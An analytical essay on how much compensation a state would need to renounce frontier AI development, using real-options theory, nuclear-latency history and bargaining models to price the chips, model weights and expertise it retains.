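# Pricing retained breakout capacity into compensation for renouncing frontier AI

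## What a state gives up, what it keeps and what it is paid

Compensated renunciation of frontier AI is a so far hypothetical international agreement in which one state, the renouncing state, promises not to develop frontier AI and other states compensate it for the promise. Frontier AI means systems at or beyond the most capable level anyone has reached at the time. A rival is a state that relies on the promise and provides some or all of the compensation. Compensation is anything the renouncing state gets under the agreement that it would not otherwise have got, whether cash, technology or protection.

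The ban covers only the development of frontier AI, so a renouncing state could still use AI in its hospitals and ministries, buy access to foreign models and train weaker ones of its own. It would give up the chance to control a frontier system, the military power and profits that may come with one, and some of its independence. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), treats technological self-determination as a motive in its own right, because most countries risk depending on foreign AI systems while having little influence over how companies build them. A renouncing state would be agreeing to remain in that position.

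As of January 2025, the report counted mainly the United States and China as frontier AI states, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates also pursuing frontier AI. The renouncing state could therefore be one of the two leaders or a middle power with one ambitious company. The bargain would have the same structure in either case, though the sums would differ enormously.

### What the state keeps

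Signing a promise does not remove the ability to break it. Latency, or retained breakout capacity, is the set of means a renouncing state keeps that would let it resume frontier development. In AI it comes to six things:

- Chips are the specialised processors that train and run AI models, and operators can switch them from permitted work to a forbidden training run.
- Power means the electricity supply, along with the data centres and cooling it feeds, without which the chips sit idle.
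- Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone holding a copy can start from that model instead of from nothing.
- Staff are the researchers and engineers who have run large training projects before and could do it again.
- Data is the text, code and practice problems from which models learn.
- Know-how is the body of algorithms, training recipes and hard-won tricks, much of it in people's heads, where no inspector can lock it up.

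Retained assets such as chips and engineers have no obvious common unit, but their combined effect can be measured as breakout time, which is the time from a decision to resume until the state reaches the forbidden capability. The more latency a state has, the shorter its breakout time. A state with many chips but few experienced staff could have the same breakout time as a state with the opposite problem.

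### Where the measure comes from

Both concepts come from the study of nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2010) used the "nuclear latency" question to mean how quickly governments with different levels of expertise and technology could build a nuclear weapon. He listed several policy disputes that depend on the answer, such as how fast Iran could make a weapon from its stock of low-enriched uranium, whether it would help to lengthen the ninety-day notice for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and whether disarmed states in a world without nuclear weapons could rearm in five days or would need five years. The disarmament case is the closest to a renunciation of AI, because in both, the value of a promise depends on how long it would take to undo.

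Negotiators have since used the measure as a target when designing agreements. The best-known example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, whose limits were meant to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

Past attempts to measure nuclear latency went badly wrong, in a way that bears on AI. Sagan reviewed the indexes that political scientists had built to count "nuclear-capable" states. Stephen Meyer had no direct data on explosives and electronics specialists for his 1984 index, so he used the manufacture or assembly of cars, together with the manufacture of radios and televisions, as a proxy. He counted 34 capable states in 1982. Richard Stoll updated the index, assuming that any state could buy uranium on the open market, and counted 48 in 1992. His count left out North Korea, which had by then removed plutonium-bearing fuel from its Yongbyon reactor.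 A later index by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea for 2001, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test.

Sagan argued that the indexes measured general industry, for which data were easy to find, and neglected enriched uranium and plutonium, without which a state cannot build a bomb. He also faulted the technical literature, in which engineers estimated how long the physical steps would take but left out how urgently a leader wanted the weapon and whether the bureaucracy could deliver it. He advised against looking for a single measure of latency.

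An estimate of breakout time should probably start with advanced chips and the weights of strong models, which are the scarce inputs. An AI agreement that counted computer science graduates or all data centres would repeat the first error. The second error is harder to avoid, because any breakout time assumes a state that is trying hard and is reasonably well organised. The estimate can be far off for a state that is neither.

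### Breakout time applied to AI

A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, applied the measure to AI. It concerns a general pause in frontier development, without compensation, but the question of where to draw the line is the same. The proposal would draw it where a skilled and well-funded team would still need some minimum time to get from permitted systems to gravely dangerous ones, meaning AI that can improve itself with no human help or enable biological weapons attacks on people. Most other pause proposals would freeze AI at today's level, ban some named dangerous capability, or cap the chips a developer may hold.

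The proposal asks for a minimum breakout time of two to three years, well above Iran's one year, because AI progress is so hard to forecast. The author wants to be confident that the true figure is at least one year, which would give slow institutions time to react, but concedes that this floor is somewhat arbitrary. If estimates are too long by a factor of three, an estimate of three years still leaves a tolerable one year, while an estimate of one year leaves only four months, which is too short. The proposal in effect multiplies the least time governments need by the error they should expect.

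Forecasting is hard partly because progress towards dangerous AI speeds up as it nears the goal. Researchers use each generation of models to help build the next, so going from 80% to 100% of the way takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. Suppose, for illustration, that the earlier stretch takes twelve months and the later one six. A state stopped at 80% then has half as far to go as a state stopped at 60%, but its breakout time is only a third as long, at six months rather than eighteen.

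The argument is that uranium differs from AI because enriching the first half of a bomb's worth does nothing to speed up the second half, which takes just as much work. This is true of quantity but less true of grade, since most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is done by the time the material is fit for a power reactor. But AI models help to design better AI models, and enriched uranium has no similar effect on centrifuge design.

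Chips and model weights can also substitute for each other. In the proposal's rough example, a pause that permits a stronger model and a given number of chips may leave about the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and twice as many chips. A renouncing state could therefore bargain over which assets to keep without changing its breakout time. Breakout time can also change after the parties sign. If someone leaks a method that makes training a fifth more efficient, breakout time shrinks for every state, even those that have complied. The proposal would respond by lowering the permitted level, if necessary by destroying the weights of previously legal models.

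A target of two to three years is demanding, because the author estimates that fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace. A state at the frontier could not meet that target by stopping where it is. It would have to give up capability it already has, and the author's instinct is that the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models should be deleted. Deletion can set a state back only so far, since models whose weights anyone can download trail the leading ones by an estimated six to eight months, and no treaty can recall those copies. A leading state would therefore be asking for payment for things it already owns as well as for a future it had given up.

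### What the payment can consist of

GovAI's report gives the fullest list of what a state could be offered in return for renouncing frontier AI, though it has a different purpose. Dennis and colleagues define AI benefit sharing as any effort to give people in other countries access, or faster access, to the economic and social gains from AI, and much of their focus is on poorer countries. They also note that leading states could make benefits conditional on compliance with safety protocols. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a shorter account of the same work by Clare, Manning and Dennis, adds that sharing could calm a race by making losing it seem less harmful. Paying a state to leave the race altogether would extend that idea.

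The report sorts benefits into three groups. One is development resources, which include computing power, data, technical talent and information about how to train models. A group of states might set up a shared pool of computing, as European governments share the particle accelerators at CERN. These resources are an awkward form of compensation for a renouncing state, because they are close to what makes up its latency. A rival that gives the state chips as compensation shortens that state's breakout time, which is what the rival worries about. Dennis and colleagues warn more generally that some kinds of sharing raise security concerns.

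Access to finished AI systems avoids much of this. A company can let foreign users query its models through an application programming interface (API), which keeps the weights on the company's servers, and governments can subsidise the price. The renouncing state can then use the model without gaining the means to build its successor, and the supplier can cut off the service. Publishing a model's weights also shares access, but it can't be undone and it adds to the state's breakout capacity.

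The third group is money, which could be a share of AI companies' profits or of the tax revenue from them, paid directly, through a global fund or as equity. Clare and colleagues consider it the most flexible form for recipients but expect it to be very hard to set up. It may also do little for a country that wants a say in how AI develops.

The three groups do not include security assurances. The nearest item is sharing defensive applications, such as tools that strengthen cybersecurity or detect an emerging pandemic. A state that gives up a technology with obvious military uses would surely want more, perhaps a promise of protection or a promise that its rival will not use frontier systems against it. Such an assurance belongs on the list, even if it is the hardest item to value.

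Two of the obstacles in GovAI's report would lower the value of almost any offer. The first is redundancy. API prices are falling fast, and users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. If a state will get most of the benefit of AI through the market anyway, only the extra benefit from subsidised access counts as compensation. The second is coercion. If a state comes to rely on a rival's models, the rival can use that reliance to press unrelated demands, and a prudent government would value the offer less because of that risk.

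### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The first session took place in September during the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Tariff cuts were also on the agenda, so either government could use these consultations to offer economic concessions in return for restraint in AI, though the spokesman described no such exchange.

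Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to open a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a further round due in November (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. In early November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would exchange practices for testing models before release. The dialogue came with no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

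Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent later said the two sides had reached an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

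Washington has continued to limit China's capacity without paying for it. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent confirmed that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under licence. In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department moved to restrict the chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Export controls, the obvious alternative to a paid renunciation, require no compensation but secure no promise from the rival. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

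No existing agreement pays a state to forgo frontier AI. Written terms exist only in proposals, including a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and a scheme called Plan A, so any price put on renunciation today is illustrative. Negotiators of the first real agreement will have to settle how many chips, engineers and model weights the renouncing state keeps. A state that keeps more of them gives up less and might accept less compensation, but its rival gets a promise that can be undone more quickly. It is unclear whether leaving a state more breakout capacity makes the deal cheaper or more expensive, and for which side.

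## How retained capacity lowers the payment a state needs to join

A renouncing state that keeps some latency gives up less than its promise suggests, because it may one day use what it has kept. Calculating how much less requires valuing the ability to act later. Economists developed a method for doing this with factories, mines and building land, and it applies fairly well to treaties.

### The value of being able to wait

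A real option is the right, without the obligation, to make an investment later. The name comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the share rises above that price, the holder can buy it and keep the difference; otherwise, the holder loses only what the option cost. A firm that owns a plot of land and knows how to build on it has a similar option. The economists Dixit and Pindyck gave the theory its first detailed treatment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

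Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) earlier explained the idea with a widget factory. The factory costs $800, takes no time to build and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. With interest at 10%, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now earns $300 more than it costs.

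The firm can also wait a year and build only if the price rises. It then has an even chance of paying $800 for a factory worth $1,650, and otherwise spends nothing. That plan is worth $386 today, compared with $300 for building now, so the flexibility is worth $86. Someone who wanted the firm never to build would have to offer it at least $386.

Uncertainty makes the option more valuable. Suppose next year's price could be $180 or $20 instead. Building now still earns $300, because the average price hasn't changed, but waiting is now worth about $536. The firm earns more if the price rises, and it can avoid the loss if the price falls by not building. Nobody knows what frontier AI will be worth to a particular state, so the option to develop it could be valuable even to a government that has no current plan to do so.

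A firm that waits also gives up the sales it could have made in the meantime, so in Pindyck's example a factory costing less than $642 is worth building at once. He also points out that a firm may be unable to wait, for instance when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm, and this exception matters a great deal for AI.

### The participation price

The participation price is the least compensation for which the renouncing state will join. A state that signs gives up its option to develop frontier AI freely, but it receives the payment and keeps its latency. It will join if the payment and the latency together are worth at least as much to it as the option. The participation price is therefore the value of the option without a deal, minus the value of the latency.

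The retained value depends on four things: the chance that the state will want to resume (q), the chance that a breakout succeeds (s), what a completed breakout would be worth (B), and the cost of keeping the capacity in working order (c). If A is the value of the option without a deal, the participation price P is:

P = A − (q × s × B − c)

The following numbers are illustrative. Let A be 100, so that every other amount is a percentage of the option the state gives up, and let B be 160. A breakout can be worth more than the original option because A is already discounted for the chance that another country reaches the frontier first. Under the deal, rivals have held back, so a state that broke out might have the frontier to itself for a while.

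Let q, the chance that the deal breaks down and the state resumes, be 25%. This could happen because a new government takes over, a rival cheats or the payments stop. Assume for now that upkeep is zero. Suppose also that rivals find and stop breakouts at a rate of 0.05 a month, roughly a one-in-twenty chance each month. A breakout that takes t months then succeeds with probability s = exp(−0.05t). A quarter of 160 is 40, so the formula reduces to P = 100 − 40s.

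| Breakout time | Chance of success | Value of latency | Participation price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 74% | 29.6 | 70.4 |
| 12 months | 55% | 22.0 | 78.0 |
| 24 months | 30% | 12.0 | 88.0 |
| No latency | 0% | 0 | 100 |

A state that could break out in six months would therefore join for about 30% less than a state that kept nothing. The discount is limited because a state expects to use its retained capacity only one time in four, so even one that could resume overnight would need a payment of 60.

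Each extra month of breakout time also raises the participation price more when the breakout time is short. Lengthening it from six months to twelve adds 7.7 to the price, or about 1.3 a month, while lengthening it from twelve to twenty-four adds 9.9, or about 0.8 a month. A state that already needs a year to break out loses less from another month's delay, since rivals would probably catch it anyway.

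The chance of resuming, q, is probably the hardest input to estimate, and the result is very sensitive to it. With a breakout time of six months, the participation price is 88.1 if q is 10% and 40.7 if q is 50%. So the government that most expects to break the deal, or to see it collapse, would join for the least money. A rival should be suspicious if a state with a lot of retained capacity asks for surprisingly little.

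### How landowners are paid for the same thing

Governments already buy promises of this form from farmers. In a conservation easement, a landowner sells or gives a public body or land trust a permanent restriction on how the land can be used. *Agricultural Conservation Easements*, a fact sheet, puts the easement's value at the land's market value minus its value under the restrictions. If a farm would sell for $1 million to a housing developer and $400,000 to another farmer, the owner gets $600,000 for agreeing never to build. If the owner keeps the right to build one house, and that right adds $100,000 to the restricted farm's value, the payment falls to $500,000.

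According to the fact sheet, stricter agreements and stronger pressure from developers both tend to raise the value of an easement. Likewise, a state should need more compensation if it keeps less latency, or if frontier AI is close and looks lucrative.

For easements made since October 2003, the Maryland Agricultural Land Preservation Foundation has required sellers to choose, when they apply, whether to keep eligibility for up to three family lots, keep eligibility for one unrestricted lot, or waive lots altogether. Carroll County, also in Maryland, pays owners to permanently retire their land's development potential and will spread the payment over twenty years.

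Some retained rights can eliminate compensation altogether instead of just reducing it. US tax rules let the donor of an easement claim a deduction only if the rights the donor keeps don't defeat the purpose of the gift. The Code of Federal Regulations, in its 2002 text, gives the example of a 900-acre property in full view of a national park. An owner who reserves the right to build one house on each 90 acres gets no deduction, because even ten scattered houses would ruin the view. In a variant where part of the land is out of sight, an owner may reserve up to twenty houses and still qualify, because they would stand in clusters that the park's visitors generally can't see. Similarly, a large stock of chips in an inspected data centre would probably do less harm to an AI agreement than a small stock nobody can find.

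The comparison with an easement fails because enforcement differs. A farmer who sells an easement gets a lower price only for keeping rights he may lawfully exercise. Keeping a bulldozer in the barn doesn't lower the price, because a court would stop him from using it to violate the easement. A renouncing state has no right to break out, and its latency is valuable only because no court can reliably stop it. The state is in effect paid less for keeping a capacity it has no right to use.

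### What latency is worth while nobody uses it

The formula counts latency only for the day on which the state resumes. Latency may also be valuable at other times, because other governments know about it. In 1977 Ivan Kukoč, a Yugoslav general, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He added that whether it had to start making a bomb depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". Yugoslavia had no bomb, but it had reactors and a small plant for extracting plutonium.

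Fuhrmann argues in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* that the capacity to build nuclear weapons can deter. The simplest way is to threaten to acquire the weapon if others misbehave, as President Gamal Abdel Nasser did in 1961 when he said Egypt would get atomic weapons if Israel built them. A country can also rely on its enemies to see that a long war would give it time to build a bomb and use it. Fuhrmann's example is Japan, which the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 1999 could have a crude device within a year. Or a country can leave others unsure whether it already has a bomb. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the coalition's commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Saddam Hussein might have one. Iraq had begun a crash programme only the previous August, and it failed.

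These cases are good evidence that leaders make such threats and that their opponents consider them, but weaker evidence that the threats work. Israel is widely believed to have assembled its first bomb by 1967 despite Nasser's warning, and the coalition invaded despite Schwarzkopf's fear. Fuhrmann, drawing on a database of latent nuclear capabilities and twenty case studies, argues that latency deters under certain conditions. The country needs a known capacity to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, and the stakes must be high enough for others to believe it would accept the consequences of going nuclear. If it threatens only to acquire the bomb, it must also show restraint, so that others expect it to stay unarmed if they leave it alone.

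Retained capacity deters other governments only if they know about it, which suggests that breakout time alone is a poor guide to deterrent value. In the early 1980s Argentina and Belgium could have built a nuclear bomb in about the same time, but only Argentina still had an active programme to produce fissile material. Other governments worried about Argentina, while Fuhrmann finds no sign that anyone was thinking about a Belgian bomb.

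Several scholars doubt that latency deters much. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz thought that a mere capacity to build weapons would invite instability, and the strategist Colin Gray called the idea of a latent deterrent "appallingly poor". More recently, Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark concluded that latency by itself "provides few security benefits".

Much of their case concerns delay. An attacker may win before the defender has built anything. Germany and the Soviet Union, for example, overran Poland in little more than a month in 1939. Leaders also care less about a punishment that arrives years later, perhaps under their successors. Carrying out the threat is also expensive for the country that makes it, and it can do so only once. Fuhrmann accepts that these are all real obstacles but thinks a short breakout time removes some of them.

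It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. The threat to resume carries over, since a renouncing state could tell its rivals that it would return to frontier development if they cheated. But it's hard to say how a state would use a newly trained model to punish an invader, as it could with a bomb. Deliberately keeping a rival in doubt would also be a bad strategy under a paid agreement, because the rival is paying to be free of that doubt. Any deterrent value that unused latency did have would be subtracted from the participation price. For example, if it were worth 5 to the state with a six-month breakout time, the price would fall from 70.4 to 65.4. The evidence for such a value is thin, so zero is the safer starting assumption.

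### Decay, upkeep and attack

The discount for latency shrinks if the latency won't last. In *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, Dixit and Pindyck (1997) studied a firm that can add capacity later, but at a cost that rises exponentially over time, as in mining or construction, where other firms gradually use up the best deposits and land. The firm's ability to expand later is a call option, whose value falls towards zero as the cost of expanding rises. In the extreme case, the firm can expand only immediately or never, so it has no option to expand later.

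A renouncing state's breakout time could lengthen after it signs. Its chips would age, and if export controls or the agreement itself kept it from buying new ones, it would fall further behind each year. Its best engineers might leave for countries where they could still work at the frontier, and those who stayed would get out of practice. The participation price depends on the breakout time the state expects to have when the deal fails. A state that signs with a breakout time of six months but expects it to reach twenty-four months by then should ask for 88.0 rather than 70.4. Technical progress may counteract this by shortening breakout times even for states that do nothing.

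Upkeep reduces the discount directly. In the example, a breakout time of twenty-four months makes latency worth 12.0, so a state that had to spend more than 12 to maintain it would be better off without it. The real cost would depend on what the state keeps. Revenue from permitted work can cover the upkeep of chips, and storing model weights costs very little. A team held ready for a frontier training run that may never happen is more expensive, because the state has to pay its members and find them something to do.

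Attack is the most serious of the three risks because it can give latency a negative value. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered a preventive attack on another country's nuclear plants. Large data centres are hard to hide and would be obvious targets. Suppose the state with a six-month breakout time faces a one-in-five chance that a rival destroys its capacity before the state can use it and does other damage worth 50. The latency is then worth 13.7 instead of 29.6, and the participation price rises to 86.3. If the other damage came to 120, the latency would have a slightly negative value and the state would be better off without it.

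An agreement could lower that danger by permitting the state to keep the capacity if it declares it. A government that bombed declared and inspected data centres would be attacking something it had agreed to. That might not restrain a rival that believed a breakout was under way, but the state would be safer than if it had kept the same chips without permission.

### When the rival does not pause

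The figure of 160 for a completed breakout assumes that rivals refrain from developing frontier AI while the deal lasts. If they keep developing it, the renouncing state's position is closer to Pindyck's exception, in which a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

The finance researcher Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this situation. Two states can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of human intellectual work. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability p the system is safe and yields a prize V, of which a share k goes to the other state, the follower. With probability 1 − p the system is unsafe and causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The expected payoffs are:

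Leader: (1 − k)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: kpV − (1 − p)D

A state will want to deploy first once the payoff from leading exceeds the payoff from following. Setting the two payoffs equal gives V = I / ((1 − 2k)p). The catastrophe harms the leader and the follower equally, so its size cancels out and does not affect when the race ends.

Suppose I is 10, p is 0.8, D is 100 and k is zero, so that the winner takes everything. Each state will want to deploy first once the prize exceeds 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5. Between those figures, a state deploys at an expected loss because letting the other side deploy would be worse. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the break-even prize rises to 262.5, but each state still wants to deploy first once the prize exceeds 12.5.

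In Tan's model, the option to deploy later is worth almost nothing once someone else has deployed. The follower suffers just as much as the leader if the leader's system is unsafe, and gets nothing if it is safe. Waiting therefore doesn't protect the follower the way it normally protects a firm from a bad investment.

A completed breakout could therefore be worth far less than 160 to a renouncing state if its rival has kept going. If it is worth 40, the participation price becomes 100 − 10s, which gives 92.6, 94.5 and 97.0 for breakout times of 6, 12 and 24 months. A state that could resume in six months would then accept only about 7% less than a state that kept no capacity. So a government that pays another country to stop shouldn't expect retained capacity to lower the payment much unless it also holds back its own development.

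Tan considers three ways to make waiting valuable again. The first is private liability. A regulator would require whoever deploys first to post a large sum beforehand, which they would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader faces this cost, so it doesn't cancel out, and it gives a state a reason to hold back. Tan concedes that the ideal sum, twice each state's loss from the catastrophe, is more than anyone could post. The second is reliable verification, which can assure a state that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, making the race less urgent. It can also backfire near the end, when a state that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system. The third is to share the prize. With the numbers above, giving the follower 40% raises the threshold at which states start to race. The new threshold is 62.5, also the break-even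 point for deployment, so the suicide region disappears. Compensating a renouncing state with a share of its rival's AI profits would have some of this effect, since the state would gain from the rival's success.

The near-zero value of waiting depends heavily on Tan's assumption that the follower gets almost nothing. A country that finished six months behind might still do well out of AI, particularly if it could buy access to the winner's systems. Tan compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment and leaves valuing the option to wait for future work. Tan also treats the two states as identical, so both face the same danger and would be equally careful.

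*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a less gloomy result by making the danger depend on how states behave. In its model of superintelligence, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing to maximise safety removes that risk. If governments think losing control would be harmful enough, each does better to pause. If they think it would be somewhat less harmful, both prefer a mutual pause, but each needs to trust the other to keep it. When the two states are nearly level and neither fears a catastrophe enough, they race, much as in Tan's model.

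A government that fears losing control of AI also has a lower participation price, because it puts less value on its option to develop frontier AI. But it puts less value on a future breakout too, so its latency reduces the price by less. If both values were 40% lower than in the original example, the state with a six-month breakout time would join for 42.2 instead of 70.4, and the discount for its latency would fall from 29.6 to 17.8.

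## How retained capacity raises the payment needed to keep the promise

In the running example, a state that could break out in six months would sign for a payment of 70.4. That payment makes signing better than staying out, but it may not make keeping the promise better than breaking it, so a government can sensibly join an agreement that it will later want to violate.

### The compliance price

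The compliance price is the smallest compensation, forfeited on violation, that makes keeping the promise better than breaking it. If it complies, a state that has already signed receives the payment P and keeps its latency, which is worth 40s as before.

If the state breaks out now, it forfeits the payment. It gets the full 160 from a completed breakout with probability s. If its rivals stop it, it suffers a penalty of 20, which stands for sanctions and lost trade. It will comply if:

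P + 40s ≥ 160s − 20(1 − s)

The right-hand side comes to 180s − 20, so the condition is:

P ≥ 140s − 20

| Breakout time | Chance of success | Compliance price | Participation price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 74% | 83.7 | 70.4 |
| 12 months | 55% | 56.8 | 78.0 |
| 24 months | 30% | 22.2 | 88.0 |

The payment has to be large enough both to persuade the state to sign and to keep it complying afterward. With a breakout time of twenty-four months, the payment needed for signing is about four times the payment needed for compliance. With a breakout time of six months, a state paid 70.4 will sign and then do better by cheating, since complying is worth 100 to it and breaking out is worth 113.3. A state that could resume overnight would need 120 to comply. That is more than the 100 it gave up, because a breakout is worth more while rivals are holding back.

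Only compensation that the state would lose by cheating counts towards the compliance price. If the state receives 40 of its 83.7 on the day it signs and nobody can recover that money, only the remaining 43.7 deters it from cheating. Access to a foreign model through an API counts in full as long as the supplier can switch it off.

A harsher penalty can replace part of the payment. If the penalty for a failed breakout were 100 instead of 20, the compliance price would fall to 63.0 at six months and 20.7 at twelve, and at twenty-four months the state would comply without payment. But the penalty applies only to breakouts that fail, so it does least to restrain the states most able to break out. The harsher penalty reduces the price by only 21 at six months, compared with 36 at twelve.

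Penalties also deter less if the state expects to suffer them anyway. In a commentary on sanctions, the Washington think tank CNAS (2019) argued that the United States had repeatedly punished adversaries, including Iraq and Libya, even when they took steps to limit their nuclear programmes. If a renouncing state expects a 50% chance of sanctions costing 20 even if it complies, its compliance price rises by 10 at every breakout time.

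### Why an unused capacity can earn a payment

A model by the political scientist William Spaniel shows that paying a state to end its nuclear programme can work, even if the state could take the money and build anyway. In *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), Spaniel recalls watching Barack Obama urge Iran in 2009 to accept concessions in exchange for ending its programme. He thought the idea naive and set out to prove that such diplomacy must fail.

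The model has two players, a rising state that could build nuclear weapons and a declining state that would lose relative power if it did. They bargain over a separate issue, such as territory, in a game with no final round. In each round the declining state offers a division of the disputed benefits. The rising state can accept the offer, go to war, or invest in building the weapons. If it builds, the declining state can attack before the weapons are ready or let the rising state finish them. Once the weapons are finished, the two bargain again on terms that favour the newly armed state.

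Suppose, in a separate made-up example, that the disputed benefits are worth 100 a year. The rising state would get 30 if it could never arm and 60 once it had armed, and a weapons programme would cost it the equivalent of 10 a year. Arming would therefore net it 50 a year, so an offer of 50 a year is enough to make arming unattractive. The declining state keeps 50 instead of the 40 it would keep against an armed opponent. The deal is possible because it saves the 10 a year that the weapons programme would cost.

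*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) finds three ranges. If the declining state would rather attack than let the rising state finish the weapons, the rising state doesn't build and gets nothing extra. With the numbers above, this happens if a war would leave the declining state with more than 40 a year. If building costs too much, here more than 30 a year, the rising state again doesn't build and gets nothing extra. Between these two ranges, the declining state immediately offers concessions that match the value of the programme, and the rising state accepts.

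The declining state keeps paying because the rising state would start to build weapons if the payments stopped. The capacity to build therefore earns the rising state concessions in each round, even though no weapon exists. That capacity also helps make the payer's promise believable, which matters because a renouncing state has no court to enforce the promise.

More capacity doesn't always bring more money, however. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post about the model, points out that a rising state can be worse off if its weapons are too cheap to build. If the programme in the example cost nothing, the declining state would have to offer the full 60 and would save nothing by paying. If arming also brought a much larger shift in power, the declining state might prefer to attack. *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel 2016), a talk on the same research,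 likewise argues that rising states sometimes gain when their nuclear options become more expensive. A renouncing state might therefore benefit from giving up some AI chips before it negotiates.

The historical evidence for paid restraint is weaker than the theory. Spaniel (2019), in *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?*, observes that more than five times as many states could develop nuclear weapons as have, and attributes the gap to agreements. But in two of his three ranges, states refrain without payment, so we can't tell from the gap alone how many were paid.

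The basic model also assumes that nobody can build in secret. Spaniel found that when the rival is unsure about the other side's ability or past activity, the rival's best offer can leave some chance that the other side builds. An AI agreement would probably face this problem, since training runs are harder to detect than reactors.

### When the window is closing

Spaniel's deal depends on the rising state still being able to build next year. If it expects to lose that ability, the two sides face a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and the reason to break it. The rival would like to promise permanent payments, but both sides know it will stop paying once the rising state can no longer build. The rising state therefore builds while it still can.

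A changing threat of attack has the same effect. The two sides can settle if preventive war is never an option. But Spaniel (2019) explains in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War* that a state that is safe from attack today but won't be later faces a "window of opportunity". It must build weapons now or receive no concessions once its rival can threaten it. Spaniel applies this to the Soviet Union after 1945. The United States was too exhausted by war to attack, but the Soviets expected that to change and tested their first bomb in 1949.

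Suppose the state in the running example can break out in six months today but expects its capacity to decay, so that it would need 24 months by the time the deal might collapse. Breaking out now is still worth 113.3, but the latency it would keep by complying is worth only 12.0 instead of 29.6. This raises the compliance price from 83.7 to 101.3.

An agreement that gradually wears down a state's breakout capacity makes the state safer to deal with later but more tempted to cheat now. The rival may also create this temptation if it continues its own frontier development. The renouncing state could reasonably fear that a rival with much better AI would soon be able to disable its data centres, and that the rival would then have no need to keep paying.

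### Early deals and late deals

Spaniel's basic model has a single step from unarmed to armed, but real programmes advance over years, and the terms on offer change as they do. In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), the political scientists Bas and Coe show that a deal to stop a programme is possible only if costly conflict would occur without one. If it would, deals are most likely early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the rival believes the programme is close to success.

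Sanctions enforce an early deal, while the threat of immediate conflict enforces a late one. In another model, by Bas and Coe, a rival can observe a weapons programme only imperfectly and, without a deal, waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. That suggests why deals are rare midway through a programme. Sanctions may no longer hold back a state that has come halfway, and a rival that is still waiting can't credibly threaten to attack at once.

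A late deal must nevertheless be more generous than an early one. Leaving aside what the state needs in order to sign, the compliance price is, for example, 22.2 for a state twenty-four months from the frontier that faces sanctions costing 20, and 63.0 for a state six months away that faces an attack costing 100. The second price is nearly three times as high even though the punishment is five times as severe.

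A state that expects a better offer later may also refuse an early deal and continue its programme. Suppose the state twenty-four months away expects to get 63.0 later. If it would lose nothing by failing, it should turn down 22.2 today whenever it sees more than about a 35% chance of reaching the later deal. If failure meant an attack that caused a loss of 100, it would need a chance of about 75%. An early payment can therefore secure restraint if the rival would attack a programme in its middle years, but probably not if the rival would only watch.

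Bas and Coe tested their predictions against the historical record of deals over nuclear programmes and found support for them. But that record contains few cases. Only a few dozen states ever built plants to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, according to *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015), so interpreting a handful of cases differently could change the pattern.

If the theory carries over to AI, the United States and China are already in the late stage, and a middle power with one ambitious company is in the early one. Paying the middle power now would be cheaper, but the paying government would also have to convince the middle power that no better offer will come later. That is hard to believe, because if the company did approach the frontier, the paying government would probably prefer a generous payment to a conflict.

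### Threats and assurances

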